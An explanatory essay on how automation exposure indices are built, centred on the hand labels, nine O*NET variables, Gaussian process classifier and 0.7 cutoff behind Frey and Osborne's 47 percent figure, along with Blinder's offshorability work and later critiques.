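# Hand-labeled occupation judgments in automation exposure indices, and their lessons for forecasting AI capabilities

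## What is an automation exposure index?

An automation exposure index is a set of scores for how much of each occupation's work a technology could do or speed up. Economists and computer scientists build these indices, and governments, consultancies and newspapers use them to estimate how many jobs a new technology might affect. For nearly all of them, a rater reads a description of some work and judges whether a machine could do it, and the scores are then calculated from these judgments. The rater may be a researcher, a paid annotator or, more recently, a language model.

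Estimates of exposure vary widely. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of computerization. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016) started from the same scores, accounted for differences in tasks among people in the same occupation, and estimated 9 percent. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had several AI models rate the same tasks with the same rubric (the written rules a rater follows), and the models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, AI could affect 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks, depending only on which model did the rating.

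### What the raters look at

Most indices take their descriptions of work from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database covering about 900 to 1,000 occupations. Occupation analysts filled in the first version, and surveys of workers and occupation experts keep it current, as *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* explains.

Raters can score several units in O*NET. The coarsest is the occupation, which has a short summary of its duties. Each occupation also has a list of tasks written in free prose. These task descriptions are detailed but hard to compare across occupations. In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Alan Blinder found 20 tasks listed for child care workers and nine for data entry keyers, with none in common. The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010) reports the same complaint about O*NET's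 predecessor, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose task descriptions gave analysts no common language for different jobs.

O*NET describes occupations by their work activities and the abilities they require. Blinder used a standard list of 41 work activities, each of which has an importance score from 0 to 100 for every occupation. "Assisting and caring for others" scores 84 for child care workers and 4 for data entry keyers. O*NET also lists detailed work activities, which are narrower actions shared by tasks in several occupations, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions". The 52 abilities, which include stamina and oral expression, describe the worker more than the work.

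No unit is clearly the right one to label. A label is a rater's judgment on one unit, such as 1 for automatable and 0 for not. A single label on an occupation has to cover thousands of people whose days may look quite different. Rating tasks gets closer to the work but takes close to 19,000 judgments. Rating standard activities takes fewer judgments but loses the context. Blinder gives the example of "communicating with persons outside the organization", which O*NET rates as important for editors and telemarketers. A human reader knows that they do this by email and telephone, but the score doesn't include that information.

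### From a label to a headline number

Builders of automation exposure indices follow the same six steps, whatever the technology. The first is to choose a unit to rate, and the second is to choose whether the raters will be the researchers themselves, machine-learning specialists, crowd workers or language models.

The question given to raters has to specify a technology, a date and a standard of success, at least implicitly. For the most widely used language-model index, Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model of mid-2023 could do a task as well as an average worker in half the time. That wording comes from *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven indices. Replacing "half the time" with "at lower cost", or 2023 with 2033, may change the labels even if the raters all agree with one another.

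The fourth step extends the answers to units that nobody rated. Frey and Osborne had labels for 70 occupations and used a statistical model to fill in the other 632. The fifth step combines task scores into occupation scores, usually by averaging, sometimes with more weight on tasks that take up more of the working day. This weighting made little difference for one of the seven indices in the 2026 comparison. Finally, a cutoff converts the scores into a count of jobs. Frey and Osborne called occupations scoring above 70 percent high risk and added up their employment.

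Some of these choices have no correct answer. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) describes a new task-level index that seven downloadable AI models rated under a common rubric. Its biggest difference from the 2023 benchmark came from how much credit to give a task that AI could handle only with software nobody has built yet, and had little to do with what AI can do. According to the paper, no data can settle how much credit is right.

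### Capability, exposure, adoption, employment

Public discussion of these numbers mixes up four things. *Capability* is what a machine can do when tested. *Exposure* is a judgment about how much of an occupation's work that capability, present or expected, covers. *Adoption* is actual use of the technology in workplaces. *Employment change* is the change in the number of jobs.

Inferring exposure from capability takes some guesswork. If a language model drafts good contracts, a rater still has to decide how much of a lawyer's work is drafting, and whether the draft counts if a lawyer must check it. Exposure usually covers both helping workers and replacing them, so a high score is compatible with either. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Eloundou index as the percentage of an occupation's tasks that a language-model tool can assist with. The National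 Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) distinguishes automation, which hands a worker's task to a machine, from augmentation, which lets the worker do it better or do something previously infeasible.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* points out that law, ethics and price can keep firms from adopting machines even where jobs are exposed. A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. Where firms do adopt machines, workers may move to other tasks, so employment need not fall.

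Adoption is hard to measure directly. Several recent measures use logs of chatbot conversations, which record real use, but the people who use a given chatbot are not a representative sample of the workforce. When Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, replaced one platform's data with another's and kept the rest of their analysis the same, the estimated employment effect changed by a factor of 1.9.

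### Routine work

Economists were sorting jobs by their vulnerability to computers well before anyone built an AI index. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, introduced the standard scheme. It separates cognitive from manual tasks and, more importantly, routine from non-routine ones. A task is routine if it can be written down as explicit rules. Computers can follow rules, so they should replace labor in routine tasks, whether cognitive, like bookkeeping, or manual, like repetitive assembly.

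The scheme fit the past well. In the literature that Frey and Osborne review, employment fell in middle-income routine jobs and grew in well-paid cognitive jobs and low-paid manual ones. The 2003 model is also partly about adoption, because in it firms replace workers when machines can do a task more cheaply. Frey and Osborne assessed only technical capability.

The weak point of dividing work into routine and non-routine tasks was the premise about what computers cannot do. Levy and Murnane argued in 2004 that a left turn against oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding the rules for it. In October 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne give this as the reason for their study. They reasoned that if machines could do more than follow rules, the line between routine and non-routine work no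 longer marked the limit of automation, and a new one was needed.

### Offshorable work

The other forerunner dealt with offshoring rather than automation. In the 2000s many American economists worried that cheap telecommunications would let firms move service jobs abroad, and several tried to count the jobs that could move.

J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer wanted a measure that didn't rely on opinions, so they used geographic concentration within the United States. If an occupation clusters in a few places, its workers presumably serve customers elsewhere, and a service that can be sold across the country might also be sold overseas. By this measure, 38 percent of US workers were in tradable occupations. Blinder admired the idea but thought some of the results bizarre. Lawyers and judges came out as 96 percent tradable, farmers as 65 percent, and telephone operators and data entry keyers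 as 7 percent. Jensen and Kletzer later added an index based on O*NET job characteristics, such as high information content and no face-to-face customer contact. *Measuring tradable services and the task content of offshorable services jobs* reports that a selection of their tradable occupations had these characteristics.

Blinder had also wanted an objective ranking but gave up on it. He and his research assistant read the O*NET entries and assigned scores by hand, starting with a short decision tree. If the worker had to be at a particular US location, the occupation scored 0 to 25 and Blinder treated it as impossible to offshore; 533 of 817 occupations fell in this group. If the worker had to be neither at a particular US location nor near the rest of the work unit, as with editors and programmers, the occupation scored 76 to 100. Occupations whose workers only had to be near their unit,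 such as factory workers, scored 26 to 50 if the whole unit had to stay in the United States and 51 to 75 if it didn't. Within each band the pair used judgment, drawing on O*NET's importance scores for the more personal work activities. Financial analysts got 76 and sales managers 26.

The scores are ordinal, so an occupation scored 100 is more offshorable than one scored 95, but the size of the gap has no meaning. The scores also depend on Blinder's assumption that communications would improve steadily for a decade or two without breakthroughs, which put college teaching in the safe group. Blinder, himself a professor, acknowledged that this judgment might reflect his own hopes. He wrote that electronic delivery of lectures is vastly inferior, or so "we believe (or is it that we hope?)".

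Counting every occupation that scored above 50 as offshorable gave a total of 22.2 percent of jobs. Lowering the cutoff to 37 raised the share to 25.6 percent, and lowering it to 26 raised it to 29.0 percent.

Blinder then checked the ranking in two ways. For a mechanical comparison he took five O*NET attributes that suggest face-to-face work and computed, for each occupation $j$,

$$S_j = \sum_{i=1}^{5} I_{ij}^{2/3} L_{ij}^{1/3},$$

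where $I$ is the attribute's importance and $L$ the level of it that the job requires. A low $S$ should mean an offshorable job. Across 259 occupations the rank correlation with Blinder's own scores was only 0.16. He took this as evidence against mechanical rankings, and the individual cases help him (the formula made telemarketers one of the harder jobs to move), though he conceded that a skeptic could turn the same number against his judgment.

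For the human comparison, Blinder hired a human resources professional to rate the same occupations with the same definition and database, without seeing his scores. Among the 202 occupations that both thought at least conceivably offshorable, the rank correlation was 0.38. On the yes-or-no question of whether an occupation was offshorable, Blinder reported agreement in roughly 80 percent of cases and a kappa of 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The counts printed in his paper do not support either figure. They show agreement on 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent, and his own formula then gives a kappa of about 0.44, which indicates moderate agreement.

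*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019) matched Blinder's scores to census data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between offshorability and job growth over the following decade. But the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations Blinder had ranked as most offshorable. The report drew on data from Upwork, an online freelancing marketplace with an interest in remote work, and the test came early in Blinder's window of a decade or two. Blinder had also declined to estimate how many jobs would leave. Still, the results are consistent with the scores roughly identifying which work could be done elsewhere, but not who would end up doing it.

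### Asking the workers instead

Blinder next worked with Alan Krueger to test whether the answer depended on who was asked. Their 2009 working paper, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, became a journal article in 2013. It used a telephone survey of 2,513 people in the US labor force, conducted in the summer of 2008. The response rate was 17.9 percent, which they describe as hardly unusual for such surveys.

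The survey yielded three measures of each job's offshorability. Respondents said whether their work could be done remotely. Blinder and Krueger inferred offshorability from answers about face-to-face contact and how much quality would suffer if the work were done remotely. Professional coders rated each job's offshorability on a five-point scale, seeing only the worker's description of the job.

The totals agreed nicely, at around a quarter of all jobs. The composition did not.

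| Percent offshorable | Workers' own classification | Inferred from workers' answers | Professional coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management, business and financial | 46.3 | 53.8 | 16.4 |
| Office and administrative support | 29.5 | 34.7 | 41.2 |
| Production | 13.5 | 27.6 | 80.7 |
| Service | 11.0 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| All jobs | 25.3 | 27.5 | 20.3 |

Blinder and Krueger raised the coders' total to 22 or 23 percent to allow for future improvements in technology. Job by job, any two measures agreed in 70 to 79 percent of cases, but coders and workers answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 64 percent of the time, because every measure put most jobs in the "no" column. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, ran from 0.19 to 0.47.

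Production work shows how such a gap arises. A machine operator asked about physical presence will think, correctly, that the job requires being in the factory. The coders considered whether the factory could be in China, because their instructions listed assembling or packaging a product among the signs of an offshorable job. Blinder and Krueger write that the coders rated 81 percent of production jobs offshorable "following our instructions".

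They judged the coders the most accurate because the coders' answers seemed more reasonable and the coders agreed with one another, though they admitted that no objective standard exists to check the answers against. In an earlier trial, two coders gave the same score in 76 percent of 298 double-checked cases. But people trained on the same instructions will tend to agree whether or not the instructions are right. The coders applied Blinder's concept of offshorability faithfully, so any mistake in the concept would also appear in their ratings.

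The survey also showed that routine work is not the same as offshorable work. By the workers' own classification, 18.3 percent of routine jobs were offshorable, compared with 32.2 percent of non-routine jobs. In the coders' ratings, routine and non-routine jobs were almost equally likely to be offshorable.

Frey and Osborne drew on both traditions. They took the question of what computers can do from the routine-task literature, and they described their procedure as similar to Blinder's, with different job characteristics in place of location and personal contact. Their example was the cashier, who has to be in the shop and face the customer. The job could not be moved abroad, but self-service technology had already taken over much of it.

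## How did 70 hand labels become the figure of 47 percent?

Frey and Osborne combined the two methods economists had used to rank jobs for offshoring, because they saw a fault in each. Scoring occupations by hand, as Blinder had done, is hard to replicate, and researchers may end up "subconsciously rigging the data" to fit what they already believe. Mechanical rankings like Jensen and Kletzer's avoid that problem, but they depend on O*NET variables collected for purposes other than measuring offshoring or automation. Frey and Osborne labeled the 70 occupations by hand, with a group of machine-learning researchers, and then used nine O*NET variables in the model that gave all 702 occupations a probability of computerization.

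The working paper appeared in September 2013. The journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a peer-reviewed version online in 2016 and in print in 2017. *The atomic structure of work* (2026) matched 653 occupations across the two versions and found that their probabilities had not changed.

### The workshop and the question

The labels drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) dates it to early 2013. According to the programme posted by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, the workshop lasted one afternoon. The participants first discussed trends in machine learning and mobile robotics, and which tasks intelligent machines might perform 10 to 20 years later. After a break, they had an hour to discuss how susceptible jobs were to automation, including some specific occupations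 and the breakthroughs needed to automate them.

An hour is a short time to label 70 occupations, and it is unclear how much of the labeling happened at the workshop. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they labeled the occupations with machine-learning researchers and drew on the workshop. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, describes a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers labeling the occupations at the workshop. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, recalled gathering experts and asking them about each task. None of these authors reports how many people took part. Coelli and Borland also point out that nobody has explained how the group combined several opinions into one label.

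The labelers had to decide whether the tasks of a job could "be sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them.

"Specified" here refers to problems where someone can measure and check success, which Frey and Osborne thought computers handled well. In their example, Google could score a translation program against human translations because United Nations documents exist in six languages. The clause about big data meant that labelers should assume the necessary data was available. "State of the art" suggests the equipment of 2013, but the question contains no date, and the workshop had discussed machines 10 to 20 years ahead.

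Frey and Osborne also tried to account for tasks being simplified so that machines can do them. For example, the robotics firm Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on warehouse floors to help its robots navigate. Builders can likewise move some construction work into factories, where conditions vary less.

The labelers gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, and otherwise a 0. A job with only one task that machines couldn't do therefore got the same label as a job in which machines could do nothing. Frey and Osborne labeled only the occupations they felt most confident about, expecting this to reduce the effect of their own biases, and left the harder cases to the model.

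The labelers gave 37 occupations a 1 and 33 a 0. Cashiers, dishwashers, taxi drivers, data entry keyers, loan officers, insurance underwriters, accountants, technical writers and medical transcriptionists got a 1. Physicians, nurses, clergy, chief executives, fashion designers, physicists, plumbers, hairdressers, childcare workers and economists got a 0. The labelers sometimes gave different labels to people who work together. Paralegals got a 1 and lawyers a 0, judicial law clerks a 1 and judges a 0, and fast-food cooks a 1 and head chefs a 0.

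### Nine variables for three bottlenecks

To extend the labels, Frey and Osborne needed to describe every occupation in the same terms. They started from what they thought would still be hard for machines, which they called bottlenecks.

Frey and Osborne's perception and manipulation bottleneck covered cluttered rooms, irregular objects and recovery from mistakes such as dropping something. They considered creative intelligence difficult to automate because programmers could not state clearly enough what makes a new idea valuable, although producing novelty was easier. Social intelligence required computers to recognize emotion in real time and to have common sense that people find hard to put into words. Apart from these bottlenecks, they argued, "it is largely already technologically possible to automate almost any task", given enough data.

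Frey and Osborne picked nine O*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks to computerization. Coelli and Borland count 246 job characteristics in the database and found no detailed justification for choosing these nine. A table of the nine variables gives each one's average in the occupations that the model later gave a low, medium or high probability of computerization.

| Bottleneck | O*NET variable | Low | Medium | High |
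|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity | 36 | 39 | 40 |
| Perception and manipulation | Manual dexterity | 22 | 34 | 36 |
| Perception and manipulation | Cramped work space, awkward positions | 19 | 37 | 31 |
| Creative intelligence | Originality | 51 | 35 | 32 |
| Creative intelligence | Fine arts | 12 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness | 51 | 41 | 37 |
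| Social intelligence | Negotiation | 44 | 33 | 30 |
| Social intelligence | Persuasion | 48 | 35 | 32 |
| Social intelligence | Assisting and caring for others | 48 | 41 | 34 |

Eight of the nine variables measure the level of an attribute that a job requires. For manual dexterity, O*NET illustrates a low level with screwing in a light bulb, a medium level with packing oranges into crates at speed, and a high level with open-heart surgery. The ninth variable measures how often a job involves working in a cramped space.

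The creative and social variables are highest in the low-probability group, as one would expect if they block automation. Manual dexterity is highest in the high-probability group.

The labelers read O*NET's free-text job descriptions and task lists, while the model had only the nine numbers for each occupation and the 70 labels.

### The classifier

A probabilistic classifier estimates how likely a new case is to belong to a given class, here the occupations labeled 1. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, describe the calculation as a function of an occupation's distance from the labeled ones. Distance is the difference between two occupations' nine numbers.

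Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier, a method that Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, had set out 15 years earlier. It assumes that each occupation $x$ has a hidden score $f(x)$, which can be any positive or negative number. This is the latent function, and Frey and Osborne suggest thinking of it as "automatability". A logistic link turns the score into a probability:

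$$P(y = 1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}.$$

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

The Gaussian process is a way of guessing $f$ without choosing its shape in advance. It treats the scores of any set of occupations as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. A covariance function determines how closely the scores of two occupations should move together. The version that did best in their tests was the exponentiated quadratic, whose standard form is

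$$\kappa(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

Occupations with similar numbers have a high covariance, so the model expects them to have similar scores. As the distance grows, the covariance falls toward zero, at a speed that depends on the length scale $\ell$. The best estimate for a new occupation $x_*$ is then a weighted sum of the scores at the labeled occupations $X$:

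$$m(x_*) = K(x_*, X)\,K(X, X)^{-1}\,\mathbf{f}.$$

Here $K(x_*, X)$ holds the covariances between the new occupation and the labeled occupations, $K(X, X)$ holds the covariances among the labeled occupations, and $\mathbf{f}$ holds the labeled occupations' scores. Those scores are unknown, because the labelers supplied only ones and zeros. Frey and Osborne handled this with a standard approximation called Expectation Propagation, although the formula they print has the labels in place of $\mathbf{f}$, which is the formula for scores that can be observed directly.

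An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose there is only one variable, social perceptiveness, and two labeled occupations. Occupation A has a level of 20 and the label 1, and occupation B has a level of 40 and the label 0. Suppose also that their hidden scores are 2 and −2, that $\ell$ is 10 and that $\sigma$ is 1. Occupation C has no label and a level of 25. Its covariance is 0.88 with A and 0.32 with B, and the covariance between A and B is 0.14. The formula gives

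$$m = \frac{2}{1 - 0.14}\,(0.88 - 0.32) \approx 1.3,$$

and the logistic link turns this into a probability of about 0.78. Nobody has looked at what people in occupation C do all day, but it now counts as high risk.

An occupation with a level of 90 is far from both A and B, so its covariances with them are practically zero. Its estimated score is then zero and its probability is 0.5, because the model's zero mean implies even odds for any occupation with no labeled occupation nearby. An occupation at 30, halfway between A and B, also gets 0.5, because the two labels cancel out. A probability near 0.5 can therefore mean either conflicting evidence or almost no evidence.

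In Frey and Osborne's design, a figure of 87 percent for a job is the estimated probability that the whole occupation is automatable, in the label's sense that all of its tasks can be automated. It does not mean that every task is 87 percent automatable or that 87 percent of the tasks are fully automatable, the two readings that Brandes and Wattenhofer raise.

### Testing the model against the labels

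Frey and Osborne compared three versions of the model. Two were Gaussian processes with nonlinear covariance functions, the exponentiated quadratic and the rational quadratic. The third was a linear model, equivalent to ordinary logistic regression, in which raising a variable always moves the probability in the same direction. The nonlinear versions allow interactions, so one variable may matter only when another is high.

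They trained each version on a random half of the 70 labeled occupations, used it to predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Their main measure was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen occupation labeled 1 higher than a randomly chosen occupation labeled 0. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

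| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Exponentiated quadratic | 0.894 |
| Rational quadratic | 0.893 |
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.827 |

A test half with 18 occupations labeled 1 and 17 labeled 0 contains 306 pairs with one occupation of each label. An AUC of 0.894 corresponds to ranking about 274 of those pairs in the right order, and an AUC of 0.827 to about 253.

This is a good result for 35 training cases and nine variables, and it means the labels follow a pattern that the variables can pick up. Frey and Osborne similarly wrote that the test had verified that their judgments were "systematically and consistently related to the O*NET variables". They also argued that slightly different training sets would be unlikely to change the results much. The splits support that for leaving some labels out, but every split used labels from the same group answering the same question. If the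 labelers had been wrong about all driving jobs, for example, the model would have learned the mistake and scored well for repeating it. The 70 were also the occupations the labelers found easiest to label, so accuracy on the other 632 could be lower.

Frey and Osborne recognized that a model could agree with their labels and still be wrong. They treated the labels as noisy measurements of a separate variable, whether an occupation is *truly* computerizable, which one can judge only once someone has computerized it. On this view, the model's estimates can correct errors in the labels.

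Walsh compares the finished model's classifications with its own 70 labels. Of the labeled occupations the model put at risk, 94 percent had the label 1. It put 81 percent of the occupations labeled 1 at risk, and classified 94 percent of those labeled 0 as not at risk. Applying a cutoff of 0.7 to the probabilities in Frey and Osborne's appendix gives the same figures. Seven occupations labeled 1 fall below the cutoff, including surveyors, transit bus drivers and delivery drivers. Two labeled 0 are above it, hunters and trappers (0.77) and waiters (0.94).

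Osborne and Frey later cited waiters as a case where the model was more accurate than the experts, pointing to Eatsa, a chain of restaurants without waiters that opened in 2016. One chain shows that some restaurants can operate without waiters, but it is weak evidence that machines can do everything waiters do elsewhere, which is what a label of 1 was supposed to mean. The model also had no information about restaurants. It gave waiters a high score because their nine numbers resembled those of occupations labeled 1.

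### From probabilities to jobs

The model gave most occupations a probability near 0 or near 1. Frey and Osborne divided the range at 0.3 and 0.7 and added up 2010 employment in each part, which put 47 percent of jobs at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. These percentages are shares of 138.4 million jobs, so the high-risk group held about 65 million. They left out another 4.6 million jobs in catch-all occupations for which O*NET had no data.

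In the appendix, about 320 of the 702 occupations have an automation probability of 0.7 or higher, which counts as high risk, and only 32 of those were labeled by hand. The rest, including retail salespersons (0.92), general office clerks (0.96) and restaurant cooks (0.96), were included in the 47 percent based on the model's estimate alone.

All workers in an occupation count toward the 47 percent if the occupation scored above 0.7, and otherwise none do. Carpenters count, at 0.72, but maids and delivery drivers, at 0.69, don't, even though the labelers had called delivery driving fully automatable. Frey and Osborne didn't explain why they chose 0.7 and 0.3 as cutoffs.

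### What the authors said they were forecasting

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs technology could replace over an unspecified number of years. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will ...", they wrote. They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation, public resistance and any new jobs that technology might create, and looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. Because they assigned probabilities to whole occupations, they didn't capture cases where a machine takes over some tasks and frees the worker for others.

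They were also wary of technological forecasts, so they declined to estimate how long the bottlenecks would last. In a footnote, they cited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

Frey and Osborne went further in other passages, writing that high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon, perhaps over the next decade or two" and that the probabilities "can be seen as a rough timeline", with the high-probability occupations going first. From this they derived two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau". In the first wave, most transport and logistics workers, the bulk of office support workers and production workers would probably be replaced by machines. The second would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence.

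The calculation gives no basis for reading the probabilities as dates. The labelers were not asked when an occupation would be automated, and the model measured only how closely each occupation resembled the ones they had labeled. Sports referees scored 0.98 and heavy truck drivers 0.79. If higher scores meant earlier automation, referees would be automated before truck drivers, yet Frey and Osborne gave truck driving as an example of work that would soon be automated.

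Readers mostly took the number as a forecast. *Robot-proof* (2019), an article from the Oxford Martin School, which had published the working paper, called it a "startling prediction". A year earlier, Osborne and Frey had insisted that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and gave no timeline. They compared it to an assessment in 1900, when over 40 percent of the workforce was in agriculture, a share that is now under 2 percent. In their view, 47 percent was not extraordinarily high for the potential reach of a new technology over a long period.

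According to Axios' *Expert doubles down*, Frey stood by the 47 percent figure and wrote in a report for the bank Citi that retail work would probably vanish in the coming decades. Ten years after the 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne wrote in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that it had estimated that 47 percent of jobs were "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics, though its abstract had said "at risk".

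## Which of the labelers' assumptions drove the 47 percent?

The yes-or-no form of the labels, the model fitted to them and the 0.7 cutoff affected the 47 percent figure more than any single label did. Some of the labels were also doubtful, but their effect is harder to measure because most later researchers reused them. In the most detailed critique, Coelli and Borland, two economists at the University of Melbourne, examined the method stage by stage and traced its main problems to the hand-labeling.

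### Assuming that the data exist

The labelers judged each occupation "conditional on the availability of big data". This condition is sensible for a question about algorithms, since it stops a temporary lack of data from determining the answer. But gathering information is a large part of many jobs.

Coelli and Borland sorted the 70 occupations into routine and non-routine work. The labelers had given a 1 to 19 of the 20 routine occupations (all but plumbers), so they mostly agreed with the older economic scheme on those jobs. They went beyond it by also giving a 1 to 18 non-routine occupations, 13 of which were cognitive jobs, including surveyors, cost estimators, market research analysts, credit analysts and insurance claims adjusters. Twelve of these 13 have average or above-average scores for the O*NET activity "getting information". A surveyor, for instance, takes the measurements that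 make up the data, and Coelli and Borland ask where the big data would come from if not from workers like these.

The clause probably had a modest direct effect on the 47 percent. Coelli and Borland found that only 11.6 percent of employment in non-routine cognitive occupations fell in the high-risk group, compared with 81.2 percent in routine cognitive occupations, which are mostly clerical and sales jobs. The 13 labels may also have raised the scores of unlabeled occupations with similar O*NET numbers. Coelli and Borland did not refit the model without those labels, so the size of that effect is unknown.

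### Accountants and the all-tasks rule

O*NET lists 17 tasks for accountants and auditors. Some look like work for software, such as assigning entries to the proper accounts. Others are harder to picture without a person, such as interviewing workers, conferring with company officials, supervising audits, inspecting cash on hand, and checking whether employees understand the organization's objectives. Under the labelers' rule, one task that machines couldn't do should have been enough for a 0. But the labelers gave accountants a 1, and the model then gave them a 0.94 probability of automation.

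Coelli and Borland infer that the labelers did not know the occupation well. The labelers may instead have considered all 17 tasks and thought each one feasible, given enough data and some simplification. That would be hard to reconcile with Frey and Osborne's argument in the same paper that computers struggled even with social interaction reduced to plain text. The paper gives only the final label, so a reader can't check which tasks the labelers considered.

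Coelli and Borland also suspect that technology experts overrate the effects of technology, much as surgeons have overrated the effects of their own treatments. This is an analogy, and they offer no direct evidence about the Oxford group.

Other experts were less sure about accountants. *The future of employment revisited* (Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge, 2023) surveyed 35 people in Austria in the winter of 2017–18, 21 of them machine-learning specialists and 14 from Austrian companies. It asked, for each of about 100 common occupations, whether algorithms or robots would substitute for the characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". That is a much weaker claim than full automation, yet more than a third of those who answered rejected it for accountants, while 93 percent accepted it for accounting and bookkeeping clerks.

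A rule that requires every task to be automatable should have produced few 1s, but the labelers gave a 1 to more than half of their occupations. So the rule alone did not inflate the estimate. The more likely cause is that the labelers applied it loosely and the final count then treated every worker in a high-scoring occupation as at risk.

### Looking for the tasks behind the scores

Brandes and Wattenhofer, two computer scientists at ETH Zurich, tried to work back from the occupation scores to individual tasks, so that people who do a job could say where the scores were wrong. They first used O*NET's data on how often workers perform each task $t$ to estimate the share $s(t)$ of the job that it takes up. They then looked for task probabilities $p(t)$ whose weighted average matched Frey and Osborne's score $p(j)$ for each job $j$:

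$$\sum_{t \in j} s(t)\,p(t) \approx p(j).$$

Many sets of task probabilities satisfy this condition. Brandes and Wattenhofer chose the set that gave related tasks in different jobs the most similar probabilities, using O*NET's list of which tasks are related.

Nearly every task came out at 0 or 1. Judges, for example, had an occupation score of 0.40. "Write decisions on cases" got a 1, while researching legal issues and writing opinions on them got a 0. No expert had rated either task. The calculation needed about 40 percent of a judge's work to be automatable, and it assigned 1s to whichever tasks best fitted the scores of other jobs. The result is hard to treat as evidence about judges, but it shows how little an occupation's score reveals about its tasks.

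In a second, more useful exercise, Brandes and Wattenhofer removed one job at a time and rebuilt its score from related tasks in the remaining jobs. The rebuilt scores differed from the originals by a little under 20 percentage points on average, but a few differed by far more. Compensation and benefits managers fell from 96 percent to 9.1 percent, and first-line supervisors of production workers rose from 1.6 percent to 83 percent. Brandes and Wattenhofer preferred the rebuilt score for the managers and thought the right score for the supervisors lay between the two.

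Computer programmers and application software developers show the same inconsistency. They share many related tasks, but Frey and Osborne's model gave programmers 48 percent and developers 4 percent. This method can find scores that are out of line with those of similar jobs, but not a mistake that a whole family of jobs shares, because it rebuilds every score from Frey and Osborne's other scores.

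### Labeling only the clear cases

Frey and Osborne cited the half-split test as evidence that their findings were robust to the choice of the 70 occupations. But the labelers had picked the occupations they were most confident about, so the test only replaced clear cases with other clear cases.

In the Austrian survey, at least 75 percent of the experts agreed on only 45 of the roughly 100 occupations, which gives some idea of how many cases are unclear. They split on secretaries (61 percent said yes), shop sales assistants (42 percent) and office cleaners (36 percent), all of them large occupations. Fewer than 75 percent agreed on lawyers and economists, whom the Oxford group had confidently labeled 0.

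How much the Oxford labelers disagreed with one another is unknown. Brandes and Wattenhofer write that 70 machine-learning experts did the labeling, and Lorenz and colleagues repeat this. Frey and Osborne's paper does not give the number of labelers, and the figure may come from confusing them with the 70 occupations they labeled.

Training only on clear cases can raise the final estimate. Lorenz and colleagues trained one of their models only on occupations where the experts mostly agreed. The predicted risk rose when they raised the required agreement from 75 to 90 percent and fell when they lowered it to 50 percent. A model trained only on obvious yeses and noes is unlikely to give any occupation a middling score, even one people would disagree about.

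Frey and Osborne treated the labels as noisy and relied on the model to correct mistakes in them. This works for scattered errors. If the labelers had wrongly given one desk job a 1 and correctly given several similar jobs a 0, the model would have moved that job's score toward the others. But it can't correct a mistake the labelers made across a whole kind of work.

### Why the scores pile up at both ends

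Frey and Osborne took the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 as a sign of two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland think the clustering is much more likely to be an artifact. The labelers had split the 70 occupations almost evenly between automatable and not automatable, and a logistic model trained on such labels tends to push its predictions toward 0 and 1.

Osborne and Frey defended the shape of the score distribution in 2018. They argued that the scores are extreme because the model is confident, and that its confidence is justified because it correctly predicted most of the labels withheld from it. They cited the AUC as the measure to compare.

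The AUC can't settle this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives four occupations probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.95, and the last two have the label 1. The AUC is 1, and two occupations are above the 0.7 cutoff. If the probabilities were instead 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, the AUC would still be 1, but no occupation would reach the cutoff. The 2013 paper also reports a log-likelihood, which does penalize misplaced confidence, but uses it only to compare the three models.

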